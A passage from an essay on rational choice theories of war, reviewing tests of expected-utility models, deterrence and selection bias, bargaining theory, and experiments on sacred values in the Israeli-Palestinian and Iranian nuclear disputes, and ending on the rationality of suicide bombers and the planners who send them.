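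Walt also suspected that a theorist can build a model to produce any conclusion he likes. As an example, he cited James Morrow's finding that war cannot arise without some form of uncertainty and Marc Kilgour and Frank Zagare's finding that deterrence can fail without misperception. The example is poor because the two findings are compatible. In the game with a weak or strong B, A knows the exact odds that B is strong and misperceives nothing, but it may still gamble on a low offer and end up at war.

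Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow, in *Sorting Through the Wealth of Notions*, answered that logic has to come before evidence. Any statement follows from contradictory assumptions, so no observation could count against a theory that contains them. Zagare (1999), in *All Mortis, No Rigor*, likewise valued models as protection against bad arguments. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow give an example from Robert Powell's work. Strategists had long argued that two nuclear powers could be driven into war by each one's fear that the other was about to strike. Powell showed that the argument works only if neither side can end the crisis by giving up what is in dispute. If either can, nuclear war happens only by accident. Powell needed no data to discover this, but his result concerns what rational leaders would do, and Walt complained that too few people had checked whether actual leaders do it.

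### Useful fiction or true description

How the rationality assumption should be tested depends on what a theorist means by it. In 2003, the political scientist Paul MacDonald distinguished two defences of the assumption. The first treats rationality as a useful fiction. The economist Milton Friedman's well-known example is an expert billiards player who makes his shots as if he had worked out the geometry, though he has not. On this view, the assumption only has to produce good predictions. The second defence treats the assumption as a true account of how people decide, in which leaders compare outcomes and odds, and the comparison causes what they do.

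How much a piece of evidence matters can depend on how the rationality assumption is defended. Many models assume that leaders revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule, a formula for how far new evidence should move a probability. Walt objects that people in experiments do not revise their beliefs that way. Defenders who hold that the models describe real thinking have to answer him, while those who regard the models as fictions can wait to see whether the predictions fail.

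The fiction defence makes models less useful for learning what leaders want, because if rationality is a fiction, so are the goals that the modeller assigned to them. For example, a model in which every state wants territory might predict wars well because territory is correlated with something else, such as having a long border to quarrel over. Its good predictions would then be no evidence that leaders want territory.

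### Reading goals from alliances

The best-known attempt to build a record of predictions is Bueno de Mesquita's book *The War Trap* (1981). Its central claim, that leaders do not start wars unless they expect to gain, had already appeared in Bueno de Mesquita's *An Expected Utility Theory of International Conflict* (1980). On this theory, expected gain is necessary but not sufficient for starting a war, so many states that could gain from a war will stay at peace.

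To test this on wars since the early nineteenth century, he needed a number for what each state wanted. *War*, an essay on the blog Entropic Thoughts, explains how he got it. He took the correlation between two states' sets of military alliances, which runs from −1 to 1, on the theory that states with the same allies mostly want the same things. He treated victory as forcing the enemy to adopt one's own alliances, and defeat as having to adopt the enemy's. He estimated the chance of winning from population, metal production, fuel consumption and military spending, with a reduction for distance. The expected utility of a war is then

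P × (gain from winning) − (1 − P) × (loss from defeat)

where P is the chance of winning. States that started wars had a positive score with a probability of 0.76, and states that did not start them had one with a probability of 0.14. In a war with one initiator and one target, a state with a positive score is therefore the initiator about 84 percent of the time.

That is impressive for such crude data, but the 0.76 is awkward for a theory of necessary conditions, because it means about a quarter of the initiators attacked when they should have expected no gain. Either those leaders were irrational or the score mismeasured their goals or chances, and we can't tell which from the statistics. A positive score is also weak evidence that there will be a war. According to the essay's figures, about a third of randomly chosen pairs have a positive score, and nearly all pairs are at peace.

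The result is probably also weak evidence about goals. Suppose the alliances of A and B have a correlation of 0.2. Perfect agreement would be 1, so A stands to gain 0.8 by winning and to lose 0.8 by losing. With a 60 percent chance of victory, A's score is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.16. If A and B were bitter opponents with a correlation of −0.5, the stakes would be 1.5 and the score 0.3. Both scores are positive because A is more likely to win than to lose. As long as no third state might join in, the alliances change the size of the score but never its sign, so the theory's predicted initiator is simply the stronger side. A list of Japan's alliances also would not have shown that Nagano preferred a lost war to surrender.

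The political scientist Harrison Wagner went further in *War and Expected-Utility Theory*, arguing that the theory did not follow from its stated assumptions and that the version actually tested looked more like a rival theory that Bueno de Mesquita claimed to have discredited. *The War Trap Revisited* (Bueno de Mesquita, 1985) revised the model by adding attitudes to risk and largely dropping the idea that one side's gain is always the other's loss.

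### Tests of *War and Reason*

Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman then replaced the single score with a game. In *War and Reason* (1992), two states can end up in any of eight outcomes, from the status quo through negotiation and capitulation to war. They tested the game on 707 observations of pairs of European states between 1815 and 1970, of which 469 were disputes and 238 were pairs drawn at random. They still relied largely on states' alliances to estimate what those states wanted.

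Walt found the tests too generous. Most checked one outcome at a time, recording only whether the model predicted it and whether it occurred. In the test for one side's acquiescence, 442 cases counted as successes because the model did not predict acquiescence and none occurred. But in some of these cases, the model may have predicted negotiation when the states went to war.

Walt also looked at the book's account of the Fashoda crisis of 1898, in which France backed down before Britain over a post on the upper Nile. In the model, France yields only if it prefers yielding to war. The book's only direct evidence of what France preferred is its foreign minister's remark that war was better than national dishonour, and he may well have been bluffing, as Walt says. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow reply that the case studies were only illustrations and that the evidence lies in the statistics. They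 also cite a retest by Curtis Signorino in which the theory did modestly at worst and well at best. Their defence is partly fair, but the goals in the statistics are estimates. In a case such as Fashoda, someone could have checked the estimate against what French ministers told each other in private.

*A Cross-Validation of Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's International Interaction Game* (Bennett and Stam, 2000) extended the tests from Europe to the whole world, applying the original methods to the years 1816 to 1984. It found support for the model among "politically relevant" pairs of states, which are usually neighbours or include a great power, but a less clear relationship among all pairs. Their companion article, *A universal test of an expected utility theory of war* (2000), estimated the odds of several outcomes at once, which partly answers Walt's objection. The model's predictions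 still correlated with states' behaviour after Bennett and Stam controlled for other influences, though the effects were again smaller among all pairs.

Bennett and Stam later compared regions. The model did reasonably well in Europe and somewhat less well in the Middle East and Asia. In the Americas and sub-Saharan Africa, conflict was rarer when the model predicted war than when it did not. They concluded that the model assumes Western preferences, but that follows only if leaders everywhere faced the same game. The model leaves out civil war, which in those two regions has been a far more common danger than invasion. A president with the same goals as a European prime minister will treat his neighbours differently if he needs his army at home to put down a rebellion.

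### Forecasts

Bueno de Mesquita's forecasts are a better answer to the charge of fitting theories to known results, because he published some of them before the events. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow list a forecast of the succession to Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, published five years before Khomeini died, and a 1990 forecast that Yasser Arafat would accept a very limited concession of land from Israel in return for peace. The forecasts came from a computer model that grew out of *The War Trap*, one version of which was called Policon.

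Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow, who are hardly neutral, quote other people's assessments of the model. Stanley Feder of the Central Intelligence Agency wrote in the agency's internal journal that it was "accurate about 90 percent of the time". He reported that it was right every time it contradicted the intelligence community, even though the agency's own analysts had nearly always supplied its data. The political scientists James Ray and Bruce Russett judged that the model's public record was substantial enough for it to deserve serious consideration as science.

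Feder's comparison with the analysts suggests that the calculation adds something to what experts already know, but it does not show how much of the accuracy comes from game theory. An average of the positions the analysts reported, weighted by each actor's power, might have done nearly as well, and 90 percent would be much less impressive if that average scored 85. The forecasts also do not test any general view of what politicians want. The experts supply each faction's goal, such as oil money or an Islamic state, and the model calculates what will happen when the factions interact. If the forecast is correct, the experts were probably right about those factions.

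### Deterrence and the crises that never happen

In 1989 the journal *World Politics* published a debate about whether leaders respond to deterrence (threats meant to stop an adversary from acting) as rational choice theory predicts. Historians and political scientists had studied many crises closely and found leaders who did not. In *Rational Deterrence Theory*, Lebow and Stein set out four assumptions that deterrence theorists usually make about would-be attackers: that they choose sensible means to their ends, take risks for gain, face no constraints at home, and know whether they are the challenger or the defender. According to Lebow and Stein, case studies show that attackers who gamble for gain in this way are fairly rare, and that attackers' calculations generally depend on factors the theory leaves out. Some leaders calculated in the way the theory describes but then acted against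 its predictions.

Most of this is evidence against a thick theory. Thin rationality includes only the assumption about means and ends, and a leader who calculates carefully but acts unexpectedly may have wanted something the theorist left out. Lebow nevertheless concluded that deterrence is inherently flawed as both a strategy and a theory, and that no reform would make the theory fit much better.

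On the other side, Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal relied partly on the useful-fiction defence. They argued that rational deterrence theory does not describe how leaders think, so evidence of muddled thinking does not refute it. They also objected that scholars chose crises as their cases, since a crisis begins only after someone has decided to risk a confrontation. When a threat deters every challenge, there is usually no crisis to study.

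An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there are 200 occasions on which a state is tempted to attack a small country with a powerful protector. In 100 of them, the protector is clearly committed to fight, and in the other 100 its commitment is doubtful.

| | Clear commitment | Doubtful commitment |
|---|---|---|
| **Temptations to attack** | 100 | 100 |
| **Challenges that start a crisis** | 5 | 50 |
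| **Attacks despite the protector's threat** | 4 | 20 |

Across all the cases in which a state was tempted to mount a challenge, clearly committed protectors suffered 4 attacks and doubtful ones suffered 20. But a historian who looks only at the crises may conclude that commitment is useless or even provocative, because threats failed in 80 percent of those with a clearly committed protector and in 40 percent of the others. Threats by committed protectors failed more often because the five states that challenged them expected a threat and were ready to fight anyway. Fearon (2002) derived this pattern from rational behaviour, showing that among crises, threats made after a challenge tend to fail in just the cases where they are the most credible signs of a will to fight.

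The same reasoning may explain why allies so often fail to help each other. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow describe work by Alastair Smith, who argued that aggressors attack when they expect the victim's allies to stay out. He found that alliances that deterred an attack had been significantly more likely to hold than those that did not.

The selection argument risks becoming an excuse. Nobody can count the temptations in the top row of the table. A country that nobody attacks may owe its safety to its protector, or it may have had no enemies. If every failure of deterrence is treated as an exception and every quiet year as a success, no evidence could count against the theory, and the charge that it is empty would be fair. Researchers have tried to avoid this by tightening the rules for classifying cases. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* presents a new set of cases from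 1895 to 1985, with stricter criteria for what counts as a deterrent threat and with compromise as a separate result between success and failure.

Signorino and Tarar (2006) built a deterrence game into their statistical model, so that the attacker's choice depends on what it expects the defender to do. Standard methods assume that the chances of deterrence and of war only rise or only fall as each factor leaders weigh increases. In Signorino and Tarar's model they can do both, so a test that uses standard methods can reject a true theory. But their analysis estimates leaders' payoffs on the assumption that they were playing that particular game, and researchers still have to read the documents to find out whether they were. In their contribution to the 1989 debate, *Deterrence and Foreign Policy*, Alexander George and Richard Smoke welcomed Achen and Snidal's admission that case studies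 had already helped to develop deterrence theory.

### How much of the bargaining theory can be seen

Fearon's theory of war is especially hard to test on historical data. Walt notes that states always have private information and always lack a world government to enforce their promises, so neither fact can explain why a war breaks out in one year and not another. "War Is in the Error Term", a 1999 article by the political scientist Erik Gartzke, raises a deeper problem. Anything that both sides can see, such as the size of their armies, will already have affected the terms they offer each other. A crisis turns into war because of factors they cannot see, and a scholar with public data usually cannot see those factors either. If Gartzke is right, a statistical model that predicts wars badly is no evidence against the theory.

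Shifts in power are easier to observe, but the evidence on them is mixed. In the two-year example, B attacked because A's chance of winning was about to jump from 30 to 90 percent. If it had been going to rise only to 40 percent, A could have bought B off. Fast-rising states should therefore be more dangerous than slow-rising ones. Yet Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow report that a study by Woosang Kim and Morrow found that the rate at which states gained power made no difference to the likelihood of war. The laboratory games of Quek and of Abbink and colleagues support the theory better, but the experimenters set the prizes and costs in those games.

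Some scholars judge leaders by how their wars turned out. Lindley and Schildkraut found that states starting wars won more than 70 percent of them before 1900 but only about a third since 1945. A low rate of victory does not prove that the initiators were irrational, since a one-in-three chance can be worth taking if the alternative is bad enough. But the large decline may mean that leaders have become worse at judging their chances, or that they more often fight for something other than victory.

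In *Wars rulers rationality*, the sociologist Michael Mann draws a harsher conclusion from a longer history, which includes the wars of the Roman Republic. He argues that most wars have been irrational in their means, their ends or both, and that emotion and ideology drove the rulers who chose them. A war counts against thin rationality if the ruler could see that it had no hope of getting him what he wanted. Irrational ends don't count against it in the same way, because a ruler who wanted glory above all, and won it with terrible losses, may still have chosen his means well.

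## Sacred values and disputes that cannot be divided

Even a ruler who craves glory will usually forgo some of it if winning it would mean losing too many soldiers. Yet many people say they would not give up certain things, such as a holy city or their nation's honour, whatever they were offered in return. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance", so that its members refuse to compare it with ordinary goods or trade it for them. Such values are a problem for the theory of war because its settlements are trades. In Fearon's model, states avoid war by dividing what they dispute, or by compensating for it with money or other concessions.

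### A very high price and no price

Someone who holds a territory sacred will not sell it at any price, and may resent being asked, whereas someone who only values it highly will sell if the offer is high enough. When state B came to value a territory ten times as much as before, it would still have sold it for ten times the old price. Tetlock and colleagues point out that shoppers feel no shame in comparing apples with oranges, however hard the comparison is. But when it comes to children or loyalty to one's country, they write that "to compare is to destroy", because a person who puts a price on either no longer counts as a proper parent or patriot.

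In their experiments, people were morally outraged by proposals that put a money value on such things. Their theory also predicts that an official who considers a forbidden trade will cause more outrage the longer he thinks about it, even if he eventually rejects it. In Fearon's model, leaders lose nothing by listening to an offer, but a prime minister who loses support merely by considering one may never find out whether a deal exists.

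Sacred values can also make choices easier. In *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, Hanselmann and Tanner measured how difficult and how upsetting people found various trade-offs, and found that difficulty and distress did not go together. An offer of money for something sacred can be upsetting yet easy to refuse. A generous offer for something people merely prize should be hard to refuse, so the difficulty of a choice helps distinguish a sacred value from a strong preference.

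A believer who would not accept the slightest risk of losing a holy city, even for a near-certain billion dollars, violates the continuity condition, so no single set of utilities fits his choices. His preferences can still be consistent if he compares options first by the probability of keeping the city, and considers the money only when those probabilities are equal. Economists call this a lexicographic ranking. It is complete and transitive, and it satisfies independence. If he also chooses the best means of keeping the city, he is thinly rational, although describing what he wants takes two numbers for each outcome instead of one.

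Taken literally, such a ranking would require the believer to spend almost nothing on himself beyond bare necessities, because the money could have bought the city a little more protection. Few people live like that. Many who call a city sacred may instead be following a rule about their own conduct, such as never to sign the city away. They can neglect the city for years, or lose it in a war, without breaking this rule. Both the ranking and the rule lead a person to refuse money for the city, but they can lead to different choices when the alternative to giving it up is war.

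### Money and apologies in the West Bank and Gaza

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) ran the best-known experiments on sacred values in a real conflict, reported in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

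All the participants opposed compromise on the issues in the survey, but some ruled it out however great the benefit to their people. Ginges and colleagues call these people moral absolutists. Among the settlers, 46 percent held that Jews could never give up part of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54 percent were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return to their former homes in Israel. About 80 percent of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

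Each participant then read one of three randomly assigned versions of a hypothetical peace deal. One third read a basic deal that required a painful compromise. Another third read the same deal with an added material benefit, and the rest read it with an added symbolic concession from the other side. There were two sets of deals for each group, all based on a two-state solution.

| | Basic deal | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
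|---|---|---|---|
| **Settlers, 1** | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them |
| **Settlers, 2** | Israel recognises the right of return as historically legitimate but takes in no refugees | Israelis live in peace and prosperity | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's historic right to the Land of Israel |
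| **Refugees, 1** | Palestinians give up the right of return | The US and the EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| **Refugees, 2** | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and refugees settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity | Israel symbolically recognises the right of return as historically legitimate |
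| **Students, 1** | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for the wrongs done to them |
| **Students, 2** | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

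Material benefits made participants who were not absolutists less angry about the deal and less inclined to support violence against it, as an economist would expect. But absolutists in all three groups were angrier about the deal with the benefit than about the basic deal, and more favourable to violent opposition.

The symbolic concessions made absolutists less hostile, though they added nothing material to the deals. Among absolutist settlers, the odds of strong support for violence fell to about a quarter of their level under the basic deal. Among absolutist refugees, the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack roughly halved, as did the odds of intense anger and disgust among the students. Participants who read of a concession did not seem any more confident that the two sides would carry out the deal, which suggests that the concessions did not work by making the deal look safer.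 They could have had that effect because Israel, for instance, would have one less pretext for taking the West Bank back later if it renounced its claim to the land.

Once the symbolic concessions are added, the settlers' first deal and the refugees' first deal are almost the same treaty, in which Israel gives up the West Bank and the Palestinians give up the right of return. Absolutists on both sides were therefore less angry about a treaty in which each side gave up something sacred than about one in which only their own side did. That is encouraging for a mediator, but Ginges and colleagues do not report that the absolutists accepted the deal with the concessions.

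### Why an offer of money might cause anger

The absolutists' refusal to trade explains why money would not win them over, but not why it made them angrier. A believer with a lexicographic ranking rejects both the basic deal and the deal that adds a billion dollars a year, because he loses the city under either. But he likes the second deal slightly better because he at least gets paid, so his ranking gives him no reason to want violence because money was offered.

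The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole proposed in 2003 that a reward can put people off because of what it reveals about the person offering it. A very large bonus, for example, may suggest that the job is unpleasant. Suppose a refugee thinks a peace deal is equally likely to be honest or a trap. He also thinks that people setting traps add money 80 percent of the time and honest negotiators 20 percent. If the deal includes money, he should raise his estimate that it is a trap from 50 to 80 percent, so he could rationally prefer the same deal without the money.

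Two surveys of Iranians tested this explanation. Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009), in *Emerging sacred values*, asked 75 Iranians about a deal in which Iran gave up its nuclear programme and the United States drastically cut its military aid to Israel. Half read a version in which the European Union also paid Iran $40 billion. Participants who thought no benefit, however great, could justify ending the programme predicted that the money would make Iranians angrier. This result held after accounting for how far participants expected Iranians to see the deal as meant to mislead them. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, found the same in a much larger survey.

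Suspicion of the deal therefore probably does not drive the effect, as far as one question can measure suspicion. But a person who fully believes that the money will arrive may still feel insulted, even furious, that somebody thought he would take it. *Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008) recounts a 2005 study in which researchers asked families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers how much compensation a bomber's family should receive. Ten thousand dinars was more acceptable than a hundred thousand, and a million was much less acceptable than either. In follow-up interviews, people accepted some payment for the loss of a wage earner or a home, but thought a large sum would make it look as if the bomber had acted for money.

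This concern about appearances can be rational. In a later paper on taboos, Bénabou and Tirole suggested that people are unsure of their own values and infer them partly from what they do. Someone may then refuse even to look at a price so that he can keep believing he is not for sale. A game theorist can model this by assigning a negative payoff to accepting a bribe. If the insult lowers an absolutist's payoff by 0.25 and the money raises it by 0.05, adding the money makes the deal worse for him by 0.2, while everyone else feels no insult and gains 0.05.

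As critics of thin rationality would say, these numbers could fit almost any result, so the explanation needs to make a prediction. It predicts that the same sum will cause less anger when its meaning changes. Atran and Axelrod describe a case in which that seems to have happened. After 1948 Israel desperately needed money, but it refused to demand direct compensation from West Germany for the property of murdered Jews and insisted that Germany first publicly express contrition. In September 1951 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer acknowledged the "immeasurable suffering" of the Jews in a speech to parliament. He also claimed, falsely, that most Germans had abhorred the crimes and taken no part in them. The speech was still enough to start talks, and Germany later paid reparations. If Israel had only been holding out for more money, a half-hearted speech should not have mattered so much.

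### How far the backfire effect holds

The Iranian surveys are weaker evidence that offering money backfires than their conclusions suggest. In the 2009 survey only eight people held the nuclear programme sacred, and they were split between two versions of the deal. Almost all the participants had a university degree, and they answered in English. Dehghani and colleagues replied, correctly, that a small sample can show a significant result only if the effect is large. But with about four people in each group, a few unusual individuals can produce a large effect.

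The 2010 survey, in Farsi, had 1,997 participants. One experiment asked 1,418 of them about a deal in which Iran would give up nuclear energy if Israel did the same, and another asked the other 579 about the same deal for nuclear weapons. Some also read that the United Nations would pay Iran $40 billion, and others that it would impose more sanctions if Iran refused. Fourteen percent held nuclear energy sacred, and 13 percent held nuclear weapons sacred. Promises and threats had similar effects, so the researchers combined them. For nuclear energy, they made people with sacred values approve of the deal less and predict more anger. For nuclear weapons, they made no difference.

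Dehghani and colleagues suggest that energy mattered more because Iranians connected it with sovereignty, national pride and religion, while many religious leaders had declared nuclear weapons forbidden. The weapons experiment may also have missed an effect, since only 75 people in it held weapons sacred. When the researchers compared the two experiments directly, the difference in anger fell short of statistical significance, and there was no sign of a difference in approval. Either way, people who said they would not trade were not reliably angered by an offer.

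In the Israeli and Palestinian experiments, people without sacred values liked a deal more when it came with a material benefit, but Iranians without sacred values did not care whether the deal came with $40 billion or a threat of sanctions. They may not have taken a hypothetical payment seriously, and if so, we can't infer much from the survey about how Iranians would respond to a real one.

Ginges and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the direction the researchers predicted and so make it easier to reach statistical significance. Their main finding about material benefits holds up without them, because the p-values, which measure how easily chance alone could produce such a result, were no higher than 0.0065 and would be at most 0.013 in a two-tailed test. One result on symbolic concessions is less secure. The concessions reduced, on average, the support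 for violence that absolutist settlers predicted, but the p-value was about 0.06 and would be about 0.12 in a two-tailed test. In the 2010 Iranian survey, the fall in approval for the nuclear energy deals also depended on a one-tailed test, though the rise in anger did not.

Much of this research comes from overlapping teams. Atran and Ginges worked on the 2007 experiments, both Iranian surveys, and later studies with Palestinians presented in *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, by Sheikh, Ginges and Atran. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts*, a separate study of Israelis, tested whether information about losses can change attitudes to a conflict. The results partly supported this idea. A warning that continued conflict threatened the country's democracy could change the minds of non-religious Israelis. This suggests that some people will reconsider when a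 conflict threatens another value they hold dear, though the study did not test offers to pay for a sacred value.

Philip Tetlock, who led the experiments on taboo trade-offs, has long doubted that most sacred values are as absolute as people say. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a trade they had called outrageous once somebody describes it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred things. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) notes that most of the research took place where little was at stake. When the stakes rise, deference to sacred values has to fall, because nobody can commit unlimited resources to every sacred cause.

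Ginges and colleagues designed their experiments partly to answer this view. Their participants lived in the conflict, and some would have lost their homes under the deals. But a refugee loses nothing by turning down an imaginary billion dollars, and doing so lets him show loyalty to his people. The 46 percent of settlers who ruled out giving up land at any price were saying what they would do, and fewer might have refused a real treaty. Some groups have refused real money. The Lakota Sioux, many of whom are very poor, turned down hundreds of millions of dollars from the United States for the Black Hills. Atran and Axelrod cite this refusal as evidence that the Sioux claim is about who they are as a people. But the Sioux also wanted the land back, and taking the money would have weakened their claim to it. Their refusal therefore shows that they value the land very highly, but it can't show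 that the value has no limit.

### What leaders said about the same trades

Unlike settlers, refugees and students, political leaders can sign treaties. In February and March 2007, Atran and Axelrod's team put similar offers to leaders of Hamas, its Palestinian rival Fatah, and Israel. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected peace without a right of return. When the interviewers added substantial American aid for rebuilding, he refused more firmly: "No, we do not sell ourselves for any amount." He said an apology from Israel would be important, but only as a beginning, because the Palestinians had lost houses and land.

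Binyamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, said "OK" to considering a deal based on the 1967 borders if all the main Palestinian factions, including Hamas, recognised the Jewish people's right to a state. He added that the Palestinians would have to change their textbooks and accept a border that kept Israel's main airport out of range of shoulder-fired missiles. Atran and Axelrod conclude that leaders respond much as their publics do, except that for leaders a symbolic concession only opens the way to bargaining over material things.

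A sceptic could read the same answers as ordinary bargaining. Abu Marzouk had an incentive to say that money would not buy him even if it would, just as a weak state in Fearon's model has an incentive to call itself strong. The interviewers also had no comparison group of leaders who heard only the basic deal. Negotiators' actions are better evidence. At Taba in Egypt in January 2001, Palestinian delegates formally insisted that Israel accept moral and legal responsibility for the displacement of the refugees. They played down this demand once Israel was willing to express some responsibility and allow a limited, symbolic return. The talks then ran out of time, because Bill Clinton was leaving office and Ariel Sharon was about to replace Israel's prime minister, Ehud Barak.

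The Palestinian delegates at Taba seem to have treated a sacred claim as open to interpretation but not for sale. Atran and Axelrod give a similar example from the end of World War II. The United States had promised to accept nothing less than unconditional surrender, and the Japanese insisted on keeping their Emperor. The Americans made clear that he could keep his title and his liberty but still called the surrender unconditional, so both governments could tell their people that they had kept their word.

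Some leaders leave no such opening. In 2009 Atran and Axelrod interviewed Ramadan Shallah, the head of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. *What Sustains Wars* quotes his answer: "I will never accept the existence of a state of Israel." Apologies can also fail. When the American defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld apologised in 2004 for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, he blamed a few soldiers and called their conduct un-American, and many Muslims dismissed the apology as insincere. A symbolic concession requires no money, but the other side may not believe it unless the leader who makes it gives up something else, such as votes or pride.

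### Drawing lots for something nobody will share

Fearon accepted that rational states could in principle go to war over an indivisible issue, one they can neither split nor settle with money. But he doubted that this happened often, because most disputes are complicated enough to leave room for a deal on something else.

Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that indivisibility cannot explain war even in theory. Suppose A and B dispute a shrine that neither will share. As in the example of the bargaining range, A would win a war 60 percent of the time. After subtracting the damage from fighting, A expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.3. If they instead draw lots with a 60 percent chance for A and 40 percent for B, A expects 0.6 and B expects 0.4. Each has the same chance of getting the whole shrine as it would in a war, without the deaths. Any draw that gives A a chance between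 50 and 70 percent is better than war for both sides.

The argument applies whenever settling who gets something would involve losses, because a lottery can always offer the same odds without them. It also applies to leaders who like risk. In the earlier example, B wanted the gamble of a war so much that no ordinary division would satisfy both sides, but a lottery would give B the same gamble without the losses.

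Whoever loses the draw will fight, because losing leaves it with nothing, while a war would give B an expected 0.3 or A an expected 0.5. Powell compares the lottery to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a lawsuit but is useless if the loser can go to court anyway. An outside power could enforce the result only if it could punish the loser for fighting, by more than 0.3 if B loses and by more than 0.5 if A loses. Powell concludes that an apparently indivisible issue is really a commitment problem, which reduces Fearon's three rationalist explanations of war to two, private information and commitment problems.

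Other scholars think indivisibility matters a great deal. The political scientist Ron Hassner argues that believers see holy places as indivisible, because a shrine loses its meaning when divided and no other place can replace it. Dumper applies this to Jerusalem in *Managing Contested Holy Sites*, contrasting the city's shrines with mineral deposits and farmland, which states can exchange, divide or pay for. Monica Toft attributes territorial indivisibility in some ethnic conflicts more to strategy. A government with many minorities may refuse to give land to one of them for fear that the others will ask for the same.

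Stacie Goddard argues that politicians make territory indivisible through how they justify their claims to it. A leader who wins support by calling a city eternal and undivided cannot easily split it later. Her book *Indivisible Territory and the Politics of Legitimacy* (2009) traces this process in Jerusalem and Northern Ireland. It quotes a British royal commission that argued for partitioning Palestine in 1937 because "half a loaf is better than no bread". The Iranian surveys fit her view that such claims can be new. Iran's government had likened the nuclear dispute to its struggle to nationalise oil half a century earlier, and within a few years some Iranians held the programme sacred.

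Powell's arithmetic already assumes that nobody will divide the shrine, so none of this refutes it. But he also assumes that people who feel this way about a shrine would prefer a lottery to a war, which is doubtful.

### Would believers accept the lottery?

Suppose both sides hold Jerusalem sacred in the lexicographic sense, so that each cares first about its chance of holding the city and only then about the costs of war. A would win a war 60 percent of the time, so it rejects any lottery that gives it less than a 60 percent chance of the city. B rejects any lottery that gives A a higher chance. The only lottery both accept gives A exactly 60 percent, and they prefer it to war because it spares them the costs. Powell's theorem still holds, but the range of acceptable lotteries has shrunk from 50 to 70 percent down to a single point. If A thinks it would win 61 percent of the time and B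 thinks A would win 60 percent, no lottery is acceptable to both. States with ordinary goals could still agree on a lottery despite so small a disagreement.

Believers may also disagree about the odds by much more than this, since each side may expect God's help in a war. They might still accept a lottery, because people have often seen the result of drawing lots as God's decision too. In the Book of Joshua, the tribes of Israel divide the promised land by lot.

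A believer who follows a rule against signing Jerusalem away would refuse the lottery even if it gave him the same 60 percent chance of winning as a war that would do far more damage. To enter the lottery, he has to promise to hand over the city if he loses, and the rule forbids that promise. If he fights and loses, he has not agreed to give up the city, and his grandchildren can go on claiming it.

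Some evidence suggests that sacred values in this conflict work like a rule about conduct. Ghazi Hamad, then the spokesman of the Hamas-led Palestinian government, told Atran and Axelrod's team that "in principle we have no problem" with a Palestinian state within the 1967 borders, which would leave most of the land to Israel. Yet Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, noted that Hamas had endured an international boycott, unpaid government workers and the risk of assassination rather than say that it recognised Israel's right to exist. If both men were right, Hamas could accept losing the land but not declaring that it had no claim to it. The interviews cannot rule out the possibility that Hamas was saving recognition as a bargaining chip.

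Powell's and Hassner's explanations then describe the same difficulty. Powell is right that the obstacle is making the loser comply. But a side whose beliefs forbid it to renounce its claim cannot make a believable promise to comply, and its rival has good reason to fear that it will fight again when it is stronger. Sacred values can therefore cause a commitment problem even where the balance of power is stable. An outside power that punishes whichever side breaks the deal would help with compliance, but not with a believer who refuses to make the promise at all.

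A more promising approach for Jerusalem is to find terms under which nobody has to renounce anything. *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* uses research on how people come to see land as sacred to argue that disputes over it are less hopeless than they look. Atran and Axelrod suggest changing what the city's sacred name refers to, which would not require anyone to call the city less sacred. Palestinians call Jerusalem "the Holy", and if they came to use that name for its Arab suburbs and part of the mount where the Jewish temples once stood, Israel might accept a Palestinian capital there.

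Something similar has already happened on the mount itself, the holiest place in Judaism and the site of the Al-Aqsa mosque. Israel captured it in June 1967. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, left an Islamic trust to run the site day to day, while Israel controlled security around it. Jews could visit but not pray there, and the chief rabbis told them not to enter because they might step on ground that religious law forbids to them. The two sides thus divided the site's uses rather than its territory, and neither gave up its claim. Israel could impose the arrangement because it had won a war, and disputes over who may pray on the mount have repeatedly led to violence since.

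## Fighters willing to die and the organisations that send them

Unlike most people who refuse to give up a holy place, a suicide bomber dies for his cause, and many observers take his death as proof that he was not weighing costs against benefits. Even if they are right, the people who chose the target, built the bomb and picked him to carry it may have weighed both carefully.

### Who dies and who plans

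A planner can treat other people's readiness to die as a resource. Suppose a bomb left at the roadside has a 10 percent chance of destroying a guarded checkpoint, while a man carrying it has a 60 percent chance because he can change his route or wait for the right moment. A planner who cares much more about destroying the checkpoint than about the man's life will send him, whether the man has considered the odds or only believes that it is his duty to go.

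The bomber can also be thinly rational. Suppose he believes that his attack will raise the chance of an enemy withdrawal by one in a thousand. Attacking is then rational if he values the withdrawal more than 1,000 times as much as the rest of his own life. But if someone equally able would go in his place, he should stay at home, since the cause would lose nothing. A volunteer who still insists on going must want something besides the withdrawal, such as honour for his family or a place in paradise.

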